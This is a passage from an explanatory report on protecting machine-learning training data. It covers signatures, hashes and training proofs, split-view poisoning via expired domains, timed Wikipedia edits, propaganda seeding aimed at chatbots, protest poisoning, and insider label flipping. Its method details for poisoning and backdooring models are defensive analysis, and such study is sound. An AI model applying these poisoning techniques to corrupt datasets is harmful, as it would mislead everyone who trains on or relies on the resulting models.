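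The publisher's signature does not cover the compressed copies that many people run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for such copies. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded everything needed to reproduce the conversion byte for byte. GGUF has no field for some of this information, such as the compiler settings of the conversion program.

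The problem can be fixed. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files in four repositories from the published information alone, even though the repositories disclosed most of their inputs. When they supplied two kinds of missing settings, they re-created seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

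The converter's signature cannot replace this test, because a converter who adds a backdoor can still validly sign the result. Even an exact match does not show that the converted model is safe, because a publisher can design the original parameters so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model.

### Rechecking samples of a training run

A trainer can also misstate which data went into a model. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), proposed a way to check this. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at intermediate points, and records which examples the model trained on between them. The trainer signs the root of a hash tree that covers the checkpoints, these records, the settings, the random seeds and the hash of every training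 example.

A verifier then chooses some of the transitions between consecutive checkpoints, without the trainer knowing in advance which ones. For each, the trainer discloses the two checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the result. Berghoff requires a digital signature. A shared-key tag would not work because the two parties do not trust each other and the verifier could forge a root.

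Suppose there are m transitions, the trainer has falsified a of them, and the verifier checks v at random. The probability that the fraud escapes is

p = (1 − a/m) · (1 − a/(m − 1)) · … · (1 − a/(m − v + 1))

In Berghoff's example, the run has 2,500 transitions, each of which may contain many training steps. If the trainer falsified 5 and the verifier checks 50, the verifier misses the fraud about 90% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time (p = 5% in the formula), the verifier would have to check 1,126 transitions, or 45% of the run. Berghoff's approximation exp(−av/m) works well for small samples but would give 1,498 here.

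| Falsified transitions out of 2,500 | Chance that 50 checks miss them all | Checks needed to catch the fraud 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 2,375 |
| 5 | 90% | 1,126 |
| 25 | 60% | 281 |

A trainer may need to falsify only one transition. Berghoff points out that the trainer can lie about the number of steps between two checkpoints and fit a large amount of poisoned data into a transition that looks ordinary in the record. The verifier could focus on transitions with unusually large parameter changes, but the trainer can spread out the change by falsifying neighbouring checkpoints. This requires more false entries, which again makes the fraud easier to catch.

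The scheme also needs a lot of storage. For a network with about 134 million parameters, Berghoff estimates at most 1 GB per checkpoint, or 2 GB with common training methods that keep extra values for each parameter. For 2,500 transitions, that is 2.5 to 5 TB. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 70 TB for the same number of transitions, counting only the 32-bit parameters.

Berghoff also assumes that the recorded information completely determines the result. Real hardware adds some randomness. Unless the trainer and verifier both use software that removes it, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the trainer can hide small changes among them.

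### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed declared rules without revealing the secret data it used. The trainer does extra work to produce the proof, and the verifier can check it quickly without repeating the computation. In principle, a trainer could prove that a model came from a particular dataset while keeping both secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

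The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, even when training changes only a small adapter. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. If the same ratio held for full training, proving a one-month run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware.

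Methods that need less computation require trust in someone or give weaker evidence. Xia and colleagues list protected hardware, which requires trust in the chip maker, and having several providers repeat the training, which works if at least one provider is honest. Rechecking saved checkpoints, as Berghoff proposes, catches fraud only with some probability.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid that computation by proving how well the finished model performs on a test. The trainer first commits to the model's parameters, which fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them, and the trainer proves the committed model's results. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verifying the proofs took less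 than half a second. These times are for separately measured parts of the model, not for a complete audit.

The amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run, because the proof does not cover the run. It therefore does not establish which data the trainer used. A backdoored model can also pass with an excellent score unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test texts.

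## Checking that data downloaded from the web is unchanged

The spam filter's chain of manifests starts with emails that the company collected itself. Many large training sets are instead published only as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from websites that the publisher doesn't control. A user may therefore get something different from what the publisher saw. A hash reveals the difference if the publisher computed it when collecting the data.

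### Replaced images on expired domains

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a published list of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. The captions are in the list itself, so an outsider can't change them, but whoever controls a web address can change the image behind it.

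*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) measured how many of these images a stranger could take over. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses return. The researchers call this attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same addresses.

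They looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer ones. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
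| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Similarity-based only |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |

At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control over 0.1% of it.

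An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. Their server returned an error instead of an image, so nobody received altered data. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for those images. They report more than 800 downloads in six months, although they logged requests for twelve. The monthly rates they list for nine of the datasets add up to at least 82, or about 490 downloads in six months and 980 in twelve.

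They also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions could still do harm. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions named a certain object with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten objects and trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of the cases, the model identified the picture as the object in the captions. In a second test, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe. Each set of 1,000 images was 0.00025% of the dataset. The percentages are rough because each comes from ten pictures and a single trained model.

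Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, the only such domain with more than ten images belonged to a domain trader whose site answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. They could have missed a small attack on one of the other domains.

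### The cost of exact hashes

The publisher can add each image's SHA-256 hash to the list, and the download program can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Because the list has thousands of unknown users, the publisher should protect it with a signature rather than a shared-key tag.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They added that publishers might leave it out because it discards a lot of good data.

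Researchers who had the original Conceptual Captions images from 2018 downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way. Websites often resize images, crop them or save them in another format. A user who insisted on exact matches would lose 62% of the images still available and keep a third of the original dataset.

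Because so many mismatches are harmless, a failed check is useless as a warning of an attack. If an attacker had replaced 1,000 of these images, they would account for about one mismatch in 1,800, and there would be too many mismatches to investigate. The program can only discard every image that fails, which stops the attack but leaves the owner unaware of it.

Most of the loss comes from checking late, so a team should download and verify a dataset soon after its release and keep its own copy. It can compute an HMAC tag over that copy and use the tag to check the data in later training runs, even if the websites change. The publisher must also compute its hashes early, because hashes that it adds years after collecting the images may cover pictures that someone has already replaced. Carlini and colleagues therefore published backup hashes only for datasets of which they had original or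 nearly original copies.

### Similarity-based hashes

A similarity-based hash, usually called a perceptual hash, is meant to stay nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. A simple version shrinks the image to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. Saving the image at lower quality might flip two or three bits, while an unrelated image will typically differ in about 32. A program that accepts up to six differences would keep most of the 1.8 million changed images.

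It would also keep many images that an attacker had prepared. In a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, each grey square is the average of 1,024 pixels, and many different pictures have the same averages, so an attacker who knows the method can adjust a poisoned image until it passes. Some poisoned images would need no adjustment, such as the altered frogs in the clean-label attack, which differ from ordinary frog photos only by tiny pixel changes. A SHA-256 check would reject all of these images.

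Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would do little to prevent their attack. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which help find broken or completely different images but offer little protection against an attacker.

### Which datasets and download programs use hashes

Published hashes help only if the download program checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but no official program to download the images. Of the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset, only one checked the hashes, and PubFig users had to start that check separately.

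After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B had previously offered hashes of the addresses and captions, which can't reveal a changed image. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

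About three quarters of the requests in the study came from one program, img2dataset, and the researchers added a hash check to it. According to Beaumont's documentation for *img2dataset*, the program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every image, but compares it with the publisher's hash only if the user turns the check on. The documentation suggests this for users who want to be "extra safe", and its example uses the outdated MD5. As of April 2025, the code had last been changed in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *img2dataset* catalogue entry.

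Two papers from 2026 suggest that practice is still uneven. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) comes with a manifest of MD5 hashes, so users can check that their copies of the medical images match the study's. The hashes are fine for finding damaged files, but MD5 is unsafe against dishonest contributors. *Theia* (2026) uses Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photos that its publishers still distribute as a list of web addresses. Theia's download program makes sure that each file is complete and replaces dead links with other images from the list, but a complete file can still be a different picture from the one the publishers labelled.

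### Edits made just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia avoids the problem of changing addresses by publishing snapshots of all its articles. Language-model developers use these snapshots widely. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same file and can confirm this with a hash. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, and if a bad edit is online when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later. The snapshot still passes the hash check, because the edit came before the tagging time.

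Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. A randomly timed edit would probably be reversed before the next snapshot, but at the time of the study, an outsider could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, because it went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From January 2021 to June 2022, about a third of the edits that volunteers reversed had been online for more than an hour.

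From these numbers, the researchers estimated that an attacker who made one well-timed bad edit to every article could get 6.5% of those edits into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. They did not edit Wikipedia to test this. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits, though it certainly would if someone tried to edit millions of articles. It also uses the timing that turned out best in hindsight. But the researchers made cautious assumptions about when each article was copied, and an attacker interested in only a few articles could try several times. The 6.5% is best read as the chance that a single edit to a typical article succeeds.

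Of the 35 other languages, 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied. Models for these languages also often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. If copying them all takes 24 hours and volunteers remove a bad edit after 2.5 hours on average, the edit is online for only about 10% (2.5/24) of the time during which its article might be copied. The attacker could restore the edit after each removal, which would weaken the protection.

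Carlini and colleagues consider a second remedy more thorough. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The editors must be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good text. In the paper's data, volunteers reversed 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives would fall from 50% to 10%.

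Neither remedy works well for articles that few people read, or for subtle changes that look correct to an editor. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Because the edit history is public, a training team doesn't have to wait for Wikimedia to act. It can take a snapshot that is a few weeks old, remove changes that editors have since reversed, and tag the cleaned copy.

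Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion web pages a month, has no editors who could correct it and no trusted original to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need to control many websites, as some propaganda networks already do.

### State propaganda in training data

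The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the network's "potential intent" to influence language models. The researchers who wrote it coined the term "LLM grooming" for this kind of activity. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls that intent almost certain. Hashes don't help against this, because the text that crawlers collect is exactly what the network published.

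DFRLab found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl. Developers filter the archive before training on it, so a page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model.

To see what a model had absorbed, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and had it continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The same test failed for another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way because most of its articles are newer than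 the model's training data.

This is good evidence that the RT article was in the training data, but not that the model repeats the claims when someone asks about Ukraine. DFRLab predicts that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models and cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues. But training on those documents made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is different from changing a model's answers about a war that thousands of other sources describe.

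The best evidence for an effect on models' answers comes from a study of China's state media. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared an open training dataset with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

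Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive state-media phrases the researchers tried. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been an unintentional by-product of propaganda written for people, but developers have to deal with it whether or not it is intended.

DFRLab recommends searching archives such as Common Crawl for harmful material and filtering it out. Blocking known websites is a first step, but it would miss most of the matching documents in the Chinese data, because only 12% came from known government or news sites and the rest were copies elsewhere. A team that keeps a manifest with the address and download date of every page can at least find and remove pages from a site that turns out to be part of a campaign.

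The mix of sources can also shift without anyone planting text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset built from Common Crawl. These media supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Among their English pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers, not because propaganda increased. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages, more than half of them from government-controlled outlets.

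### Chatbots that cite live pages

Many reports about "poisoned" chatbots concern web search, a different process in which the chatbot looks up pages after the user asks a question and uses them in its answer. This does not change the model's parameters, and the operator can stop the chatbot from using a website by blocking it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of its tests. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as describing the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". In a follow-up in January 2026, some chatbots had improved and others had not, according to La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales*. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv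 jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. NewsGuard's and NDR's figures measure different things, since a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the network.

How quickly a chatbot repeats a false claim is often a clue to whether it got the claim from training or from live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, they almost certainly found the page through live search, because developers don't retrain and release a large model within a day of a page going online.

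Text on Wikipedia can reach a chatbot by both routes, since the chatbot can read it today and a snapshot can carry it into training later. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages. Russian operators have also planned their own Wikipedia-style sites. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026), by Baker and Bengani, describes leaked documents from a sanctioned Russian agency that planned a network of these sites to influence people and chatbots. According to UNITED24 Media, one document gave about 200,000 as the number of pages already created for a campaign about Germany. These plans and figures are the agency's own, and it has reason to exaggerate its success to its clients.

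### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data to protect their own work or to oppose AI companies. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes barely noticeable changes to an artwork. An image generator that trains on enough such pictures can learn to draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. If an artist replaces an image already in a dataset with a Nightshade version at the same address, an exact hash will reveal the change, but a perceptual hash will probably still match. If the artist used the tool before the dataset's publisher collected the image, both hashes will match.

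A campaign called Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, tries to feed harmful text to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism, citing a source in The Register, reports that its members work for major American AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a large risk of collateral damage. A crawler that collects text for a university or a medical project can pick up the same pages.

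AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses such methods. The article also reports that coordinated groups got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on live pages, so the incident is not evidence that any model learned the claim in training.

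## When harmful data carries a valid tag

The Pravda pages would pass a hash check. A company that tags every file and guards its keys well can also end up with harmful data that carries valid tags, because a tag protects whatever someone originally entered.

### What a correct scheme has to accept

An unforgeable MAC guarantees that if the check accepts a record, somebody with the key almost certainly tagged it. A usable MAC also needs the converse, called correctness. For every key K and every record M,

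Verify(K, M, MAC(K, M)) = accept

Without this property, the training program would sometimes reject data that nobody had altered. The formula holds for every possible record, including harmful ones, so if M is a mislabelled recording and a key holder computed its tag, the check must accept it. A stronger algorithm or a longer key cannot change this, because the formula holds for any hash function and key length.

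Tag verification uses only the key, the record's bytes and the tag. It gives the same result whether the same three inputs came from an honest mistake, a bribed employee or a stolen password. A designer could add a rule that rejects harmful records, but that rule would be a content filter, which would have to judge what a record means without any help from the secret key.

Suppose a share s of an attacker's harmful records is already in the data at tagging time, and the attacker has a chance ε of forging a tag for each of the others. The expected share that passes is

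s + (1 − s) · ε

A 128-bit tag already makes ε negligible, so a 256-bit tag makes almost no difference. If s is one tenth, a tenth of the harmful records pass with either tag. The owner can lower that share only by reducing s, either by tagging data sooner after it arrives or by being more careful about who is allowed to enter it.

### The same 48 labels before and after tagging

Dahme caused a network to classify most trucks as cars by relabelling 48 of about 9,600 recordings. Suppose a company keeps such a dataset, with one tag covering each recording together with its label. An annotator, who assigns labels, enters the 48 wrong labels on Monday. The company tags the records on Tuesday and checks the tags on Friday, just before training. The table compares this case with one in which an intruder makes the same changes on Wednesday, and one in which both the annotator and the intruder act.

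| Who enters the wrong labels | Wrong on Tuesday | Changed on Wednesday | Tags that fail on Friday | Wrong labels left after the company restores those records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Intruder | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 18 | 18 | 30 |

In the last case, the company finds a real attack, repairs the damage and may believe that the dataset is now clean. The remaining 30 wrong labels could still ruin the truck class. Dahme tested no number below 48 but suspects that fewer would be enough.

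An annotator whose job includes correcting old labels can still do harm after Tuesday. If the annotator changes a right label to a wrong one on Thursday, the company's software will compute a new tag, as it does after any approved edit. The check therefore detects only changes made by people without permission to edit the data.

### Annotators and contractors

Annotators can enter false labels deliberately or because someone has deceived them. For example, an attacker might send them a forged instruction to label every truck without a trailer as a car. Annotators who followed it carefully would consistently mislabel those trucks.

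*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) recommends vetting the employees who assign labels, examining any software that labels automatically, and checking random samples of labels from outside. It also warns that a trustworthy supplier can pass on data that was already poisoned. A labelling firm's valid signature shows that the firm delivered the labels, but one of its workers may have falsified some of them without the firm's knowledge.

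Honest mistakes make such an attack harder to find. Berghoff and colleagues cite datasets in which as many as 30% of labels are wrong by accident. Even at an error rate of 1%, 9,600 recordings would contain 96 honest mistakes, twice as many as the false labels Dahme's attack needed. A random sample of 500 recordings has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the attack's 48 false labels, but on average it would include only two or three, along with about five honest mistakes. A reviewer could correct all of these without suspecting anyone. The best clue would be that an unusual number of the errors label trucks as cars.

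### User feedback

Many services retrain their models on what users send or click, so anyone with an account can contribute training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. A targeted version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

There is also evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common kind of poisoning his anti-abuse team at Google saw was an attempt to skew a classifier by polluting its training data.

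Suppose a phishing email reaches 5,000 real users and 300 accounts controlled by the spammer. Sixty of the real users report it as spam, and the rest delete or ignore it. The spammer's accounts all click "not spam". If the filter learns from the majority of clicks, it will treat the email as legitimate, by 300 clicks to 60. A tag over each click and its account name would be valid, because those 300 accounts did click "not spam".

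Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of harmful feedback, but it is weaker evidence of data poisoning than many writers have assumed. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it soon posted racist messages, for which the company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Other replies were Tay's own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe, and it deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, so outsiders can't tell how many of them came from poisoned learning. Tags on the users' messages would have matched whether or not Tay learned from them, because the users did send them.

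### Staged scenes and honest sensors

A company could try to guard against dishonest people by tagging data inside the camera or microphone that records it. Berghoff suggests that protecting sensor data from transmission through to the finished training set "can effectively prevent the addition of poisoned samples". That is true of samples inserted along the way, but an attacker can also stage what the sensor records.

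Suppose someone repeatedly drives a car past a roadside microphone while a loudspeaker in the car plays the sound of a truck. The microphone records the sound accurately and attaches a valid tag to each recording. An annotator who watches the traffic video correctly labels the vehicle "car". The training set now contains truck sounds labeled "car", although no device or person in the pipeline made an error.

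Camera makers have begun to address the simplest version of this problem, photographing a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. This check would not rule out a scene staged with real objects.

The information stored with a picture can be wrong too. In 2026, Canon announced a system for news organisations in which cameras sign the date and time along with other details. The time comes from the camera's own clock, and Canon warns that it may not match the actual time. The system also adds timestamps from trusted authorities, which can show that a picture existed by a certain time, but not when it was taken.

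### The Nikon camera that signed another camera's picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The signatures follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for recording where a picture came from and how people edited it. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust in their pictures.

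About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the test. Horshack used a second Z6 III, without the signing feature, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then used the signing camera's multiple-exposure mode to combine this picture with a completely black frame taken by that camera. The camera signed the result, and a public verification website accepted it. Horshack later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

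The failure was in the step before signing, where the camera's software decides what it may sign. He had neither stolen the signing key nor broken the signature method. The multiple-exposure mode did not check whether the first picture was authentic, as Zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* explains. The signature was mathematically valid, but people wrongly took it to mean that this camera had captured the scene.

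The repair exposed a second weakness. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon stopped issuing certificates and then revoked the ones it had issued. But cameras with a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, and the available verification tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the tools to check, they rejected his pictures. The revocation also covered genuine photographs, and Nikon told early users they could no longer use the signatures as proof of origin.

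The same two faults can occur in a training pipeline. If a program merges two datasets and tags the result without checking the tags on its inputs, it turns untagged data into tagged data, as the camera did. A team can test for this by giving the program an untagged file, which it should reject. The team should also try a file tagged with a withdrawn key, which the program will accept if it never checks for withdrawn keys.

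An attacker may not need to steal a key to get a false picture signed. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, got a phone's security chip to sign an AI-generated image as a genuine photograph while the key stayed inside the chip.

### How much does signing achieve?

Berghoff's scheme lets a verifier recheck parts of a training run. Berghoff writes that verifying the run "does not in itself prevent poisoning attacks", because it shows only that the trainer used the listed data. Someone still has to check that data for poison. Berghoff calls the scheme one building block among several.

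In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) propose signing each example together with its label, which makes later changes to either one detectable. An attacker can still supply altered examples that get the correct label, corrupt the labelling itself, for instance by getting hired as an annotator, or do both. Raff and colleagues argue that in all three cases the attacker can affect only new data, so the owner can return to a known good version.

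That advantage depends on knowing which version was good. Suppose the company adds 800 recordings a month from January to December, and a dishonest annotator starts in July and mislabels eight trucks a month, 48 in all. The June version is clean, and its tags prove that nobody has changed it since. But the December version and the five in between also have valid tags. If the company knows only that its newest model is bad at recognising trucks, it can't work out from the tags that it should go back to June. If the annotator has been there since January, there is no good version to go back to.

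Raff and colleagues rate poisoning by outsiders as "unrealistic" and set its likelihood close to zero, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. Two years later, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Raff and colleagues also looked for real cases of poisoning by outsiders and found none, but most of the incidents they reviewed came from one public list, and they excluded manual attacks, including the one on Tay. Bursztein's account from Google suggests that a company with many hostile users should not set the likelihood near zero.

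Their advice to sign data is sounder than their estimate of the risk. They mainly wanted to persuade companies not to use specially hardened models, which they say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. Signing takes little computation by comparison, so it is worth doing even if attacks are rare.

Dahme makes the strongest claim, concluding that cryptographic controls are "the only reliable defenses" against both of the paper's attacks. The attacker can write to any unsigned stage of the pipeline, and Dahme's examples include a malicious insider and a compromised annotation vendor. The claim is plausible for an outsider, who has no unsigned file left to alter if every stage is signed. But an annotation vendor writes the labels before anyone signs them, so a dishonest vendor can sign 48 wrong labels with its own key, and every later stage will accept them.

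The paper also contradicts the word "only", because it lists a control that would catch label flipping without cryptography. The control is to check results for each class separately, and it would work against a dishonest vendor as well as an intruder, as long as the labels in the test set are right.

These positions conflict less once we specify whether the attacker has permission to write the data. If the attacker lacks it, tags come close to the complete protection that Dahme describes. Tags do not stop an attacker who has it from getting harmful data into the first training run, but they do provide the records that Raff and colleagues want to use for recovery.

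### Checking data before approving it

A tag preserves whatever is in the data at tagging time, so it makes sense to inspect the data first. NSA and its partners advise organisations to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and to sign it at that point. They also quote a warning that signed information about a picture's origin does not show whether the picture is "true".

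Inspection takes time, however, and an intruder could alter untagged data while it waits. The company can avoid this by using two tags. It computes one when the data arrives and another after the inspection:

T₁ = MAC(K_received, M)

T₂ = MAC(K_approved, M)

The inspector's program checks T₁ before the inspection starts and computes T₂ only if the data passes. The training program accepts only T₂. The two keys must differ, or T₁ and T₂ would be identical and every record would count as approved on arrival. Both tags must also be computed over the same bytes, M. If the inspector corrects a label, the corrected record is new data and needs someone else's approval.

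### Using records of origin after an attack

When an inspection misses bad data, the company needs to find out who supplied it, what else that person supplied and which models used the bad data. It can trace this if each tagged record includes the source. The joint guidance gives such tracing as one reason to keep an append-only ledger.

In the example with the dishonest annotator, two people share the 4,800 recordings that arrive from July to December, and the software assigns each recording to one of them at random. About 130 of the recordings are trucks, so each person should get about 65. The honest annotator reports about that many, but the dishonest one labels 48 trucks as cars and reports about 17. Chance would typically change such a count by only about six. The company can make this comparison only if it has stored the annotator's name with every label and protected both with the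 same tag.

The names also let the company discard less data. Returning to the June version would remove all 4,800 later recordings, half the dataset. Discarding the dishonest annotator's work removes only 2,400, which a colleague can relabel. The company can remove the feedback from the spammer's 300 accounts in the same way if it finds that they were all opened in the same week.

If the company has no suspect, it can look for the last good version by retraining. It trains a model on the version from the middle of the year and tests it on trucks with reliable labels. If the model does well, the company tries a later version, and otherwise an earlier one. With twelve monthly versions, this takes at most four training runs. The method assumes that the fault is visible from the first bad month, but eight wrong labels may be too few for that. Repeated retraining is also far too expensive for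 a large language model.

All of this requires evidence about individual people, so each annotator needs a separate key or account on the service that computes the tags. Even then, the record identifies only the key or account, and someone who stole an annotator's password would leave the same record as a dishonest annotator. The company should therefore treat the record as a reason to investigate, not as proof of guilt.

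### Two people for every label

A company can also have several people label each example. Raff and colleagues point out that this makes it much harder for a dishonest annotator to introduce harmful data, and that many teams already use several labelers to improve quality.

Suppose 5 of 100 annotators are dishonest and would label every truck as a car. If one randomly chosen person labels each recording, a truck gets a false label with probability 5%. If two different people label it separately and the company accepts only labels on which they agree, both have to be dishonest. The probability is

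(5/100) · (4/99) ≈ 0.2%

Dahme's training set had about 182 trucks. If one annotator labeled each truck, about nine would get false labels. With two annotators per truck, the average number of false labels would fall to 0.4. For about 17 other trucks, one person would answer "car" and the other "truck". The same five people would keep appearing in those disagreements, which would help the company identify them.

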